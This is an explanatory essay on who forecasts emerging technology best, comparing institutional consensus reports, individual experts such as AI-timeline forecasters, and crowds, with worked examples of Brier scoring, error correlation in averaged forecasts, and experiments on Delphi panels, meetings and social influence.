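# Who forecasts emerging technology best: institutions, individual experts or crowds

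## What is being compared, and how a forecast is scored

Technology forecasting predicts when a machine, material or technique will appear, how well it will perform and how fast it will spread. Governments depend on these forecasts when they write rules, fund research or build infrastructure for conditions years ahead. They get them from committees and agencies, individual specialists, and crowds, meaning groups of people whose separate estimates are averaged. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) dates modern technology forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of military technology that a committee under Theodore von Kármán wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. The RAND Corporation, set up soon afterwards to assist the Air Force, developed more structured ways of questioning experts, and private companies took up forecasting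 in the 1960s and 1970s.

Institutions, individual experts and crowds often disagree, as an official would find in the summer of 2026 when deciding how fast to prepare for AI that could do most office work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which was advised by nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls it plausible that progress before 2030 will slow or stop, continue at its present rate, or accelerate dramatically, and reports little expert consensus on which is most likely. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes dated AI forecasts, is more definite. His median date for an "automated coder" is mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The crowd here is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey whose median expert expects artificial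 general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

Much of the gap between 2028 and 2050 exists because the two forecasts are about different events. Kokotajlo's event is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. LEAP's event is a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The first could happen in 2028 and the second two decades later, so both forecasts could turn out right. The median expert gave an 80% probability that AGI will arrive before 2100, and 2050 is the date by which it has an even chance of arriving if it does, so the overall chance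 by 2050 is nearer 40%.

### Three sources and their hybrids

An institutional consensus forecast is one that a committee, academy, agency or panel issues in its own name after its members have agreed on it. The extent of their agreement varies. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts, describes its *Preliminary Report* as a broad consensus and expects no member to endorse every point. For the *International AI Safety Report*, the chair has ultimate responsibility and the national nominees gave only technical feedback. An agreed text shows what the members could accept, but it is much weaker evidence that they would all give the same probability.

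An individual specialist forecast is made by one named expert on that expert's own authority. The National Research Council calls the simplest kind, which relies on the expert's intuition, a "genius forecast" and warns that it is particularly vulnerable to bias. Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland use the same mathematical model, but each chooses some of its inputs and publishes a separate median, so their results count as two individual forecasts.

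A crowd forecast combines many people's separate forecasts into an average, median or market price. On a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability. Members of a crowd need not know the subject. LEAP questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range forecasts who are usually not specialists in the subject. One way to qualify as a superforecaster, according to the institute's working paper *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), is high accuracy on Good Judgment Open, a continuous online tournament on geopolitics. Skill at forecasting geopolitics may not carry over to technology.

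Many forecasts fit more than one of these definitions. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, read a summary of the whole group's answers and may then revise their own, over several rounds. RAND developed the method because a forceful member can sway an open meeting and because members of a group tend to conform. A Delphi panel is thus a crowd that an institution has assembled and whose members have seen one another's views. A survey of experts also produces a crowd forecast, made by specialists. Committees sometimes publish other people's forecasts too. Bengio and colleagues, for example, cite a pilot study that asked how likely AI was to make six years' worth of progress in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. These are still crowd forecasts, even in a committee's report, because records should be compared by how people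 arrived at the numbers.

### What makes a forecast scorable

Scoring a forecast requires a defined event, a date and a probability. For example, in one LEAP question the panel forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take skilled humans eight hours or more, as measured by METR, an AI evaluation group. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by the end of 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. At the end of 2030, anyone can look up METR's measurement to see whether it has happened.

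LEAP's AGI question is harder to settle because AGI formally counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel's members agree that it exists. Respondents therefore have to forecast their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that an earlier question, about the share of panelists who would later pick each of several descriptions of AI progress, caused enough confusion that the institute revised its text after readers complained. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that prediction markets cover only a small sample of general-interest questions and that people game the rules for settling them.

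The institutional reports in the official's pile give no probabilities. Bengio and colleagues write that if capabilities keep improving at the current rate, AI will by 2030 complete well-scoped software tasks that take engineers several days. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI makes a similar statement. Both extrapolate a trend without estimating how likely it is to continue. The panel takes a comparable position on loss of control, a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it declines to predict a severe case and also declines to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable. That may well be the honest reading of the evidence, but no later event could count against it.

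A scenario describes what would follow from stated assumptions and deliberately leaves out how likely that outcome is. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They assign no probabilities and find the evidence too thin to discount any of the four. The UK's Government Office for Science wrote five in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) and treated their likelihood as out of scope. Civil servants use such scenarios to check whether a policy would still work in very different futures, and for that purpose a remote scenario can be as useful as a probable one. Splitting a budget between scenarios, however, requires estimates of how likely each one is, which only forecasts provide. *AI Scenarios 2030* also includes some loose forecasts without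 percentages. The Government Office for Science writes that AI capabilities will continue to increase and that it expects the market for the most advanced AI to stay highly concentrated toward 2030.

A National Research Council committee argued that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions with it than they would have made without it, so accuracy is desirable but not strictly required. A warning, for example, can prove false because somebody heeded it. This is a fair point about any single forecast, but it does not help the official choose between three sources. As the committee conceded, judging whether a decision was good takes the same hindsight as judging whether a forecast was accurate.

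### The Brier score and calibration

The usual measure, the Brier score, comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a score that would give forecasters no incentive to misstate their beliefs. In its common modern form, the score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not): (*p* − *o*)². Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 1 (the worst possible). A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

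The table compares an honest forecaster with one who hedges and one who exaggerates, for an event with a true probability of 80%.

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Forecasters get the best expected score by giving the probability they believe. If the true chance is *q*, the expected score for a forecast of *p* is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't affect the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*.

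Brier's 1950 example used ten forecasts of the chance of rain, and it rained on three of the ten occasions. Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so the 1950 scores are double the modern ones. The forecasts averaged 0.19 on the 1950 scale. Someone with no skill who happened to match the frequency by saying "30%" every time would have averaged 0.42. On the modern scale, always saying 50% scores 0.25. *AI forecasting in 2026* quotes the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 leaderboard, on which superforecasters scored 0.081 and the language model GPT-4.5 scored 0.101.

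One bad score is weak evidence of a bad forecaster, since events with an 80% chance fail to happen one time in five. Over many forecasts, the scorer can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts this way. It rained half the time when the forecasters gave a chance of 80% or more, and 7% of the time when they gave less than 20%. They could tell wetter days from drier ones, but they overstated the high probabilities, and Brier suggested that they adjust their scale.

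A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day, in a place where it rains on 30% of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. The best forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, and the events still happen about as often as predicted. The Brier score rewards both qualities.

### Simple rivals

Brier's constant "30%" is a baseline, a simple forecast that any expert ought to beat. Rain forecasters can draw on a long record of how often it rains, but a new technology usually has no such record. The usual baselines are therefore "no change", which assumes things stay as they are, and trend extrapolation, which extends a measured past trend. Each has worked in some cases. Bengio and colleagues recall that passenger aircraft got rapidly faster from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots,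 while the computing power of chips doubled roughly every two years for five decades. Extrapolation would have failed badly for aircraft after 1960, and "no change" would have failed for chips throughout.

How good a forecast looks also depends on the choice of baseline. LEAP asked its panel for the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, and a "no change" baseline leaves it there. Bengio and colleagues cite a long-run doubling time of seven months, and Kokotajlo had by then adopted four months for current progress. These rates give about 3.4 and 6.4 hours by the end of December. The median expert answered 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, almost exactly the result of the slower trend. The crowd therefore looks perceptive compared with "no change" but added nothing to the seven-month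 trend. METR's measurement reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on May 8, before the survey had closed.

Todd (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, which scores Todd's own forecasts from 2025. When Todd made them, it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or return to the older pace. Todd often forecast a pace halfway between the two, but the faster pace continued. Todd also misjudged the scale. On a logarithmic scale, a benchmark score that goes from 2% to 4% rises as much as one that goes from 10% to 20%. A scorer who picks the period and the scale after seeing the outcome can make almost any forecaster look good or bad, so scorers have to choose the baseline before they know the outcome.

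AI systems have recently begun to compete with human forecasters. Alexander reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

### Conditions of a fair comparison

Forecasters' scores can be compared only if they answered the same questions, because otherwise the events may differ and some sets of questions are easier than others. Someone who gives 2% to each of a hundred unlikely events, none of which happens, averages a score of 0.0004 without showing any insight. The superforecasters' 0.081 is therefore informative only when compared with other forecasters' scores on the same questions.

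They must also have answered on the same date. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, whereas LEAP polled its members in April and May 2026, so a direct comparison would give the crowd the advantage of half a year of extra news.

A fair score has to count every forecast, including forgotten ones. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, grades what its compilers call the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 4, 2026, it had logged 11, of which five had come due and one had come true. That is a poor record, but it covers only predictions loud enough to attract the compilers, and those with the nearest dates, often the boldest, come due first. Selection can also make forecasters look better than they are, because in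 a large enough group someone will have a good record by luck.

Finally, an individual's forecast should be compared with those of other individuals, and a group's median with other medians. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that it compared a single AI model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The same objection applies whenever a famous expert loses to a crowd, because we can't tell from the scores alone whether the crowd knew more or won only because its answers were averaged.

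## Why a group can forecast better or worse than its members

A crowd can outscore a better-informed expert because averaging cancels errors that lie in opposite directions. Suppose four people guess that a new kind of battery will take 2, 5, 6 and 15 years to reach the market, and it takes 4. Their average guess is 7, which is off by 3 years, a squared error of 9. The individual squared errors are 4, 1, 4 and 121, with a mean of 32.5. The difference, 23.5, equals the spread of the guesses, measured as their mean squared distance from their average (the mean of 25, 4, 1 and 64).

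The same subtraction works for any set of guesses. Write *x* for one member's guess, *c* for the group's average and *t* for the truth. Each member's error has two parts, *x* − *t* = (*x* − *c*) + (*c* − *t*), and squaring it gives

(*x* − *t*)² = (*x* − *c*)² + 2(*x* − *c*)(*c* − *t*) + (*c* − *t*)².

Now take the mean over all members. The middle term disappears, because distances above and below an average always sum to zero. Rearranging what is left gives

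(*c* − *t*)² = mean of (*x* − *t*)² − mean of (*x* − *c*)²,

or, in words, the squared error of the average equals the members' mean squared error minus the spread of their answers. Scott Page of the University of Michigan calls this the diversity prediction theorem.

A Brier score is a squared error, so the average of a group's forecasts never scores worse than its members do on average, however little they know. For example, if two forecasters give an event a 60% and a 90% chance and it happens, they score 0.16 and 0.01, a mean of 0.085. Their average forecast of 75% scores better, at 0.0625.

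That guarantee does not mean the average beats most members of the group. Three of the four battery forecasters came closer than the average, which one very high guess had pulled up. The median, 5.5 years, came closer than three of the four. A median always does at least as well as half the group, because the forecasts on the far side of it from the truth are further off. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (Siqueira Neto and Fontanari, 2022) found that the mean beat most of the participants in only 67% of 15,455 sets of forecasts by professional economists.

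They also warn against treating the identity as advice to seek out disagreement, because spread and individual error are not independent. If the person who guessed 15 years had said 23, the spread would have risen from 23.5 to 67.5, but the members' mean squared error would have risen more, from 32.5 to 92.5, and the average would have missed by 5 years instead of 3.

### Errors that members share

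Averaging does nothing about a mistake that everybody makes. To see how much this matters, suppose that each forecaster's error has variance *s*² and that any two forecasters' errors have a correlation of *r*. The variance of the average of *n* forecasts is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*², divided by *n*²:

[*ns*² + *n*(*n* − 1)*rs*²] / *n*² = *s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

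As the group grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the first stays the same. With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.505*s*². Two independent experts would give 0.5*s*², so the 100 experts are equivalent to about two independent ones. In general, a group of *n* forecasters is equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/*r*. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the "design effect" that the statistician Leslie Kish worked out for surveys in 1965.

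| Correlation of errors | 5 forecasters are worth | 20 are worth | 100 are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same conclusion for normally distributed errors and called the upper bounds "remarkably low". The formula also assumes that errors average zero over time, so it overstates the accuracy of a group whose members share a bias. If they all tend to be three years too pessimistic, adding more members with the same bias won't correct the average.

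The best measurements of *r* come from economics. In *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025) drew random groups of different sizes from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' predictions every quarter since 1968, and compared each group's average with the outcome. Averaging five forecasters gave most of the improvement, and averaging ten gave nearly all of it. The squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and about 60% for inflation. In the formula, these levels imply correlations of roughly 0.8 and 0.6, so the average of 40 economists' growth forecasts is little more accurate than one economist's.

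The economists do not see one another's answers before submitting their own, and Siqueira Neto and Fontanari think it reasonable to assume that the forecasts are independent. But the plateaus show that working separately does not make the economists' errors independent. People who read the same statistics and learned the same theories will make similar mistakes without speaking to each other, and a recession nobody could have foreseen will surprise them all.

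Computer models' forecasts also share errors. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined many teams' models of COVID-19 cases, and according to *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) the models fell into a few families with very similar errors. Combining them improved accuracy by 34%, compared with a theoretical 97% for independent, unbiased models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models from competing companies, all now out of date, 568 resolved questions and found that the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. On average the three models overstated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging their forecasts would still overstate it by about 11.

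Part of that 0.77 is unavoidable, since two forecasters who answer 50% to every question make identical errors. Spiro also cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, far below the economists' figures, so *r* must vary widely between groups and subjects. *r* could rise if forecasters all consult the same AI systems. Spiro looked for this in crowd forecasts on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and found no clear sign of it, but the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

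When experts share errors, adding a less accurate outsider can improve a forecast more than adding another expert. If one expert's errors have a variance of 1, averaging in a second, equally good expert whose errors correlate with the first's at 0.8 lowers the variance to 0.9. Averaging in an outsider instead, whose errors are independent and have a variance of 1.5, lowers it to about 0.63.

### What discussion adds and what it loses

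Averaging combines people's conclusions but not the facts behind them. Suppose the battery needs four breakthroughs, and each of four engineers has privately heard that a different one has already happened. Each engineer thinks three are still to come and forecasts ten years. Their average is also ten years, although all four breakthroughs have already happened. A frank conversation would correct the forecast, and that is the main argument for committees.

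Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, tested whether conversations work that way. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three fictional candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, the other two had four each, and all three had four bad points. In some groups, every member read everything. In the others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person, along with descriptions that made one or both rivals look better than they were. Together, the four still had every fact, and the experimenters had told them that other members might know things they did not.

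Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose candidate A. Of the 38 groups whose facts were scattered among members, 18% did, worse than the 33% expected from picking at random. When every member's reading favoured candidate B, the share of members who privately preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

Stasser and Titus's explanation is partly that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each of four members has a 30% chance of remembering and mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four has a 76% chance of coming up, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. People also argue for the candidate they already prefer, so they repeat the reasons for their first choice.

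Groups can still decide badly when every relevant fact has been shared. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt, in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people misleading facts and then the record of a discussion that contained all the facts, and most still missed the right answer. When Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid participants for choosing the best candidate, groups still chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, report a somewhat more encouraging result from groups of three that had to work out which of two professors was up for a teaching award. The groups talked mostly about what everyone already knew, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions. A chair can therefore help by asking each member for facts that the others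 lack.

The danger to a real committee is smaller than these experiments suggest, because their designers arranged the facts so that first impressions would mislead. Participants also chose between people, and no later event showed who was right. In Stasser and Titus's groups with scattered information, averaging would have done no better than discussion, because fewer than a quarter of the members preferred A beforehand.

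Conversation also changes people's estimates for reasons unrelated to the facts. The first figure anyone mentions can become an anchor, a starting point from which the others adjust too little. Deference and conformity, which RAND designed Delphi to limit, also shift estimates. *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds* traces the worry about conformity to the psychologist Solomon Asch's studies in the 1950s. The table shows what could happen to the four battery forecasters if the true answer is still 4 years.

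| After the meeting | New guesses | Average | Error of the average | Members' mean squared error | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 2, 5, 6, 15 | 7 | 3 | 32.5 | 23.5 |
| All move halfway to the average | 4.5, 6, 6.5, 11 | 7 | 3 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| All move halfway to the member who said 15 | 8.5, 10, 10.5, 15 | 11 | 7 | 54.9 | 5.9 |
| All move halfway to the member who said 5 | 3.5, 5, 5.5, 10 | 6 | 2 | 9.9 | 5.9 |

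Deference improves a group's forecast when the person with influence is the best forecaster and worsens it otherwise. In all three meetings where members change their forecasts, their final forecasts are equally close together, so an outsider who sees only how closely the members agree can't tell which meeting improved the forecast.

### Agreed wording, reputation and employers

A committee must also agree on a text, and the easiest way to settle a disputed paragraph is to leave out the unusual opinion. An average includes that opinion in proportion to the number of people who hold it. Of the groups Stasser and Titus studied, 47 began with one candidate ahead in support, and 43 of those chose that candidate.

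Suppose nine members of a panel see a 1% chance that a technology will arrive within five years and the tenth sees a 31% chance. Their average is 4%. The panel will probably call an early arrival "unlikely" in its report, a word all ten can accept because it fits both 1% and 31%. A government that would prepare for a 4% risk but not for a 1% risk can't tell from that word whether to prepare. Some scientists criticize climate assessments for similar reasons. However, the tenth member may have misread a paper, a mistake that discussion could expose but averaging would leave in the forecast.

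Committees and individuals are rewarded for more than accuracy. Forecasters who want attention gain from bold predictions, because people remember hits more than misses. If the gain from being the only person to get it right is ten times the loss from a miss, a forecast with a one-in-ten chance is worth making. Forecasters who fear embarrassment stay close to their colleagues' forecasts, since being wrong along with everyone else does little harm to their reputation. The Brier score removes both incentives, but only for forecasters who expect to be scored.

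Employers also bias forecasts. Engineers at a company raising money for a new technology have reason to expect it soon, and staff at an agency whose budget depends on a threat have reason to think the threat is close. On a committee, other members can challenge this bias. When most of a survey's respondents come from one industry, they share the bias, and a larger sample does not reduce it.

### The lone expert who was right

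When many people make forecasts, someone will probably predict even a surprising event by luck. If 100 forecasters each have an independent 5% chance of getting a question right, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At least one will therefore succeed 99.4% of the time, and on average five will. D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan point out that some people do better than others in any set of economic forecasts, and that the difference may be only sampling variation.

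A correct forecast is still some evidence of skill, and repeated success is much stronger evidence. Suppose 99 of the 100 forecasters have a 5% chance of being right on each question and one expert has a 50% chance. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a randomly chosen forecaster is the expert rises from 1% to about 9% after one correct forecast, and to about 50% after two in a row.

Crowds benefit from the same kind of selection. Siqueira Neto and Fontanari compare the most famous example, Francis Galton's 1907 study of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, with three less famous tests. The median guess in Galton's study was off by less than 1%. In the other tests, the crowd's average was off by 16.5% for the number of sweets in a jar, 1.8% for the length of a paper strip and 28.4% for the number of pages in a book.

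### A check against economic forecasts

Economists' forecasts offer a fairer test because the same people answer the same questions many times. In *The Accuracy of Individual and Group Forecasts*, Zarnowitz (1992) followed 79 forecasters who had each answered a quarterly survey of the US economy at least 12 times between 1968 and 1979. He compared each forecaster with the group's mean on only the surveys that person had answered, so nobody gained by skipping a difficult quarter.

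An individual's typical error was about 1.1 times the group's, and about a quarter of individuals beat the group. Averaging made some advantage for the group almost certain, but it didn't determine how large the advantage would be or how many people would do better than the group. A ratio of 1.1 means the group's squared error was about 83% of an individual's, close to the plateau that Diebold and colleagues found for growth. Both studies use the same survey, so their agreement is only a check on consistency. But Zarnowitz also found ratios of 1.1 to 1.2 in an older set of industrial production forecasts, made between 1947 and 1963 by a club of business economists in New York. Zarnowitz and Braun later found that group means generally brought large gains in accuracy over 22 years of the quarterly survey.

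The 79 forecasters showed some lasting skill. Those who forecast one quarter well tended to do well on the next, and a few regular participants beat the group in most respects. But Zarnowitz found no forecaster with a long record of superior overall accuracy. In *Do Any Economists Have Superior Forecasting Skills?*, Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2020) tested forecasters in a different survey, run by Bloomberg. After allowing for luck, they found very little evidence that anyone could beat the simple average.

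In Siqueira Neto and Fontanari's larger sample, the crowd's advantage was more modest. Its average forecast missed by 20%, a small improvement on the roughly 22% of a randomly chosen economist. A standard statistical extrapolation missed by 31%. The winner of each contest missed by only 15%, but nobody could have known beforehand who would win.

Zarnowitz found that the group's advantage also shrank as forecasts looked further ahead. For unemployment, the average individual's error was 43% larger than the group's for the current quarter and 8% larger for three quarters ahead. Zarnowitz suggests that forecasts of the near future contain more independent information than longer-range ones. If that pattern continues over decades, averaging will help least with long-range technology forecasts. Technology forecasters also answer fewer questions than economists and wait much longer to learn the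 outcome, so they have less chance to correct themselves.

Applied to technology, the theory predicts that a crowd's average will beat most individuals over many questions, by a modest margin, and that ten forecasters with varied backgrounds will do at least as well as a thousand with the same background. The crowd's worst failures should come where nearly everyone made the same assumption, and committees should then miss in the same direction. A committee should beat the average of its members' forecasts mainly when they hold different facts and someone draws them out. It should do worse than that average when most members arrive with the same mistaken opinion. Its published ranges should also leave out extreme outcomes more often than a crowd's do. After each surprise, it should be easy to find an expert who predicted it, but few of those experts should predict the next one.

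## Experiments on meetings, Delphi panels and averages

Experimenters can compare committees with crowds by randomly assigning people to meet in a group, fill in questionnaires as part of a group or work alone. They ask everyone the same questions and check the answers against the correct ones. The results are most useful to a government that has already chosen its experts and must decide whether to let them talk to one another.

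### How a Delphi study works

In a Delphi panel, a facilitator chooses the experts, writes the questions and keeps the experts apart. In the first round, each expert answers alone, typically with a number, a range around it and their reasons. The facilitator then sends everyone the median, the spread and the comments, with names removed. The experts answer again, and the cycle repeats until the answers settle or the planned rounds run out. The median of the last round becomes the panel's forecast.

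The comments let panelists share facts that the others don't know. If the four engineers who had each heard of a different battery breakthrough wrote it down in the first round, all four would know by the second round that the battery was ready. *The Delphi method*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook from OTexts, describes the facilitator as responsible for passing on important information. The panel never sees anything the facilitator leaves out of the summary.

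In a critical report on its own method, RAND counted hundreds of published Delphi studies from the United States, Europe, the Soviet Union and Japan. Few researchers checked whether the method made forecasts more accurate. *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) reviewed experiments that tested this. Delphi groups were more accurate than simple averages of separately made estimates in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other structured procedures.

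Delphi's score of 12 to two is more convincing than its five to one against meetings. If Delphi were no better than its rival and each study were a coin toss, it would do at least as well as 12 to two about once in 150 tries, and at least as well as five to one about once in nine. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, dropped two of the meeting studies because they did not measure accuracy on numerical estimates. That left three to one, and a score at least that good would occur by chance nearly a third of the time. Counting wins also ignores their size, and an earlier review by Woudenberg put Delphi only slightly ahead of ordinary meetings.

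The count also doesn't show which kind of feedback helps. Panelists who see only a median learn much less than those who also read the reasons behind the answers. According to the *International Journal of Forecasting*'s *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, the few validation studies often leave out the relevant conditions, so it is hard to tell which features of Delphi are related to accuracy.

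### Four methods on the same ten questions

Graefe and Armstrong ran their own comparison with 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania. They randomly assigned the students to 44 groups, mostly of four to six people, with 11 for each of the four methods. Every group answered ten questions, such as what percentage of Americans were aged 65 or over in 2000, given that the figure was 4.1% in 1900. Each student received $10 for taking part. The most accurate groups earned a bonus, except in the prediction markets, where the bonus went to the three best traders in each group.

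In the face-to-face meetings, students sat around a table and agreed on answers. In the nominal groups, they wrote down their own estimates, discussed them and then privately wrote down final ones. The Delphi groups completed two rounds, with comments, using web software. The prediction-market groups traded contracts with play money, and the last price counted as the group's answer.

| Method | Average error, in percentage points | Compared with meetings, question by question |
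|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | better on 2, worse on none |
| Nominal group | 5.92 | better on 1, worse on 1 |
| Prediction market | 7.07 | better on none, worse on 3 |
| Face-to-face meeting | 7.21 | |

The overall differences between the four methods were small enough to be due to chance. Graefe and Armstrong had consulted eight specialists beforehand, and all of them expected meetings to do no better than any of the structured methods. The average results fit that expectation, but not decisively. Delphi was the only method that reliably improved on the simple average of its members' first estimates. Green, Armstrong and Graefe (2007) had earlier called traditional meetings "an inefficient and ineffective method" for forecasting, a harsher judgment than this experiment supports.

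The design probably favored the meetings. The students had no bosses in the room, and the questions were general knowledge, so nobody held a crucial fact that the others lacked. When everyone has the same information, theory predicts little gain from any kind of exchange. The markets were also at a disadvantage because each had only about five traders, who could not explain why they were buying or selling.

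Graefe and Armstrong also asked the students what they thought of the process. The nominal groups rated theirs best on most measures, and the market groups rated theirs worst. Students who had met face to face enjoyed cooperating but had the least confidence in their group's answers. The Delphi groups reported the most disagreement and the most confidence. A ministry that picks a method because its experts like it will therefore tend to pick a meeting, but Graefe and Armstrong found no evidence that satisfaction is linked to accuracy.

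### Seeing other people's numbers

The best-known warning against letting forecasters influence one another is *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011). The researchers seated 144 students in Zurich in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered six factual questions five times each, including how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Between answers, they saw the group's average on two questions, all 12 individual answers on two others, and nothing new on the remaining two.

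When the students saw other people's answers, the spread of their estimates shrank sharply, but the group's error fell only slightly, by an amount that could be chance. The members' average squared error equals the squared error of the group's average estimate plus the variance of the members' estimates, so the members must have become more accurate on average.

The answers also became a worse guide to the truth. Lorenz and colleagues sorted each set of 12 estimates and gave it 6 points if the truth fell exactly in the middle and 0 if it fell outside the range. Social influence lowered the score by about one point, while the students became more confident. A government that consults several specialists who have read one another's forecasts may likewise mistake a narrow range of forecasts for certainty when the truth lies outside it.

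Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, got a more hopeful result. They randomly assigned people to one of three conditions. In a decentralised network, everyone saw the answers of the same number of other people. In a centralised network, everyone saw the same person's answers. In the control condition, people revised their answers without seeing anyone else's. On tasks such as guessing how many gumballs were in a jar, the decentralised groups' averages became more accurate. According to Becker's (2018) doctoral dissertation, which includes the experiment, the centralised groups were as likely to get worse as to get better.

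The decentralised groups improved because people whose first answers were good changed them less, so everyone else and the average moved towards them. Exchanging numbers therefore helps when the accurate members change their answers least, which a facilitator can't count on. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát, 2020) tested the exchange again with 2,000 people in groups of 20. The average moved closer to the truth in only 45% of 100 trials, which is not statistically different from chance. Groups still tended to improve when their accurate members changed their answers less.

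Another 2,000 people in the same experiment discussed the questions in a chatroom for three minutes instead, and their averages improved in 54% of trials, also no different from chance. But the overall figure hid two opposite effects. Suppose the group's average before talking is *m*, the truth is *t*, and the most influential member's estimate is *h*. If the discussion moves the group a fraction *w* of the way towards that member, the new average is

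*m* + *w*(*h* − *m*).

The new average is closer to the truth if *h* lies on the same side of *m* as *t*, unless the group overshoots the truth by more than its original error. If influential people are no more accurate than anyone else, the chance that *h* lies on the right side is the share of members whose estimates are on that side.

The battery forecasters guessed 2, 5, 6 and 15 years, for an average of 7. If the truth is 4, three of the four are on the same side of the average as the truth, so talking should help three times in four. If the truth is 12, only the person who guessed 15 is on the same side as the truth, so talking should usually hurt.

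The chatroom results fit this account. Discussion improved the average in 69% of trials when most members started on the same side of it as the truth, and in 40% when most started on the other side. Groups also did better when their most talkative member started on the same side as the truth, though talkative people were hardly more accurate than quiet ones. In groups that exchanged only numbers, the majority's starting side made little difference.

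A chair can't use this rule directly, because it requires knowing the answer. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) used four earlier experiments with 2,885 people in all to look for a clue that is visible beforehand. When a few first guesses were extremely high, giving some people more influence tended to help, because it pulled the group away from an average distorted by those guesses. When the guesses were more evenly spread, equal influence worked better.

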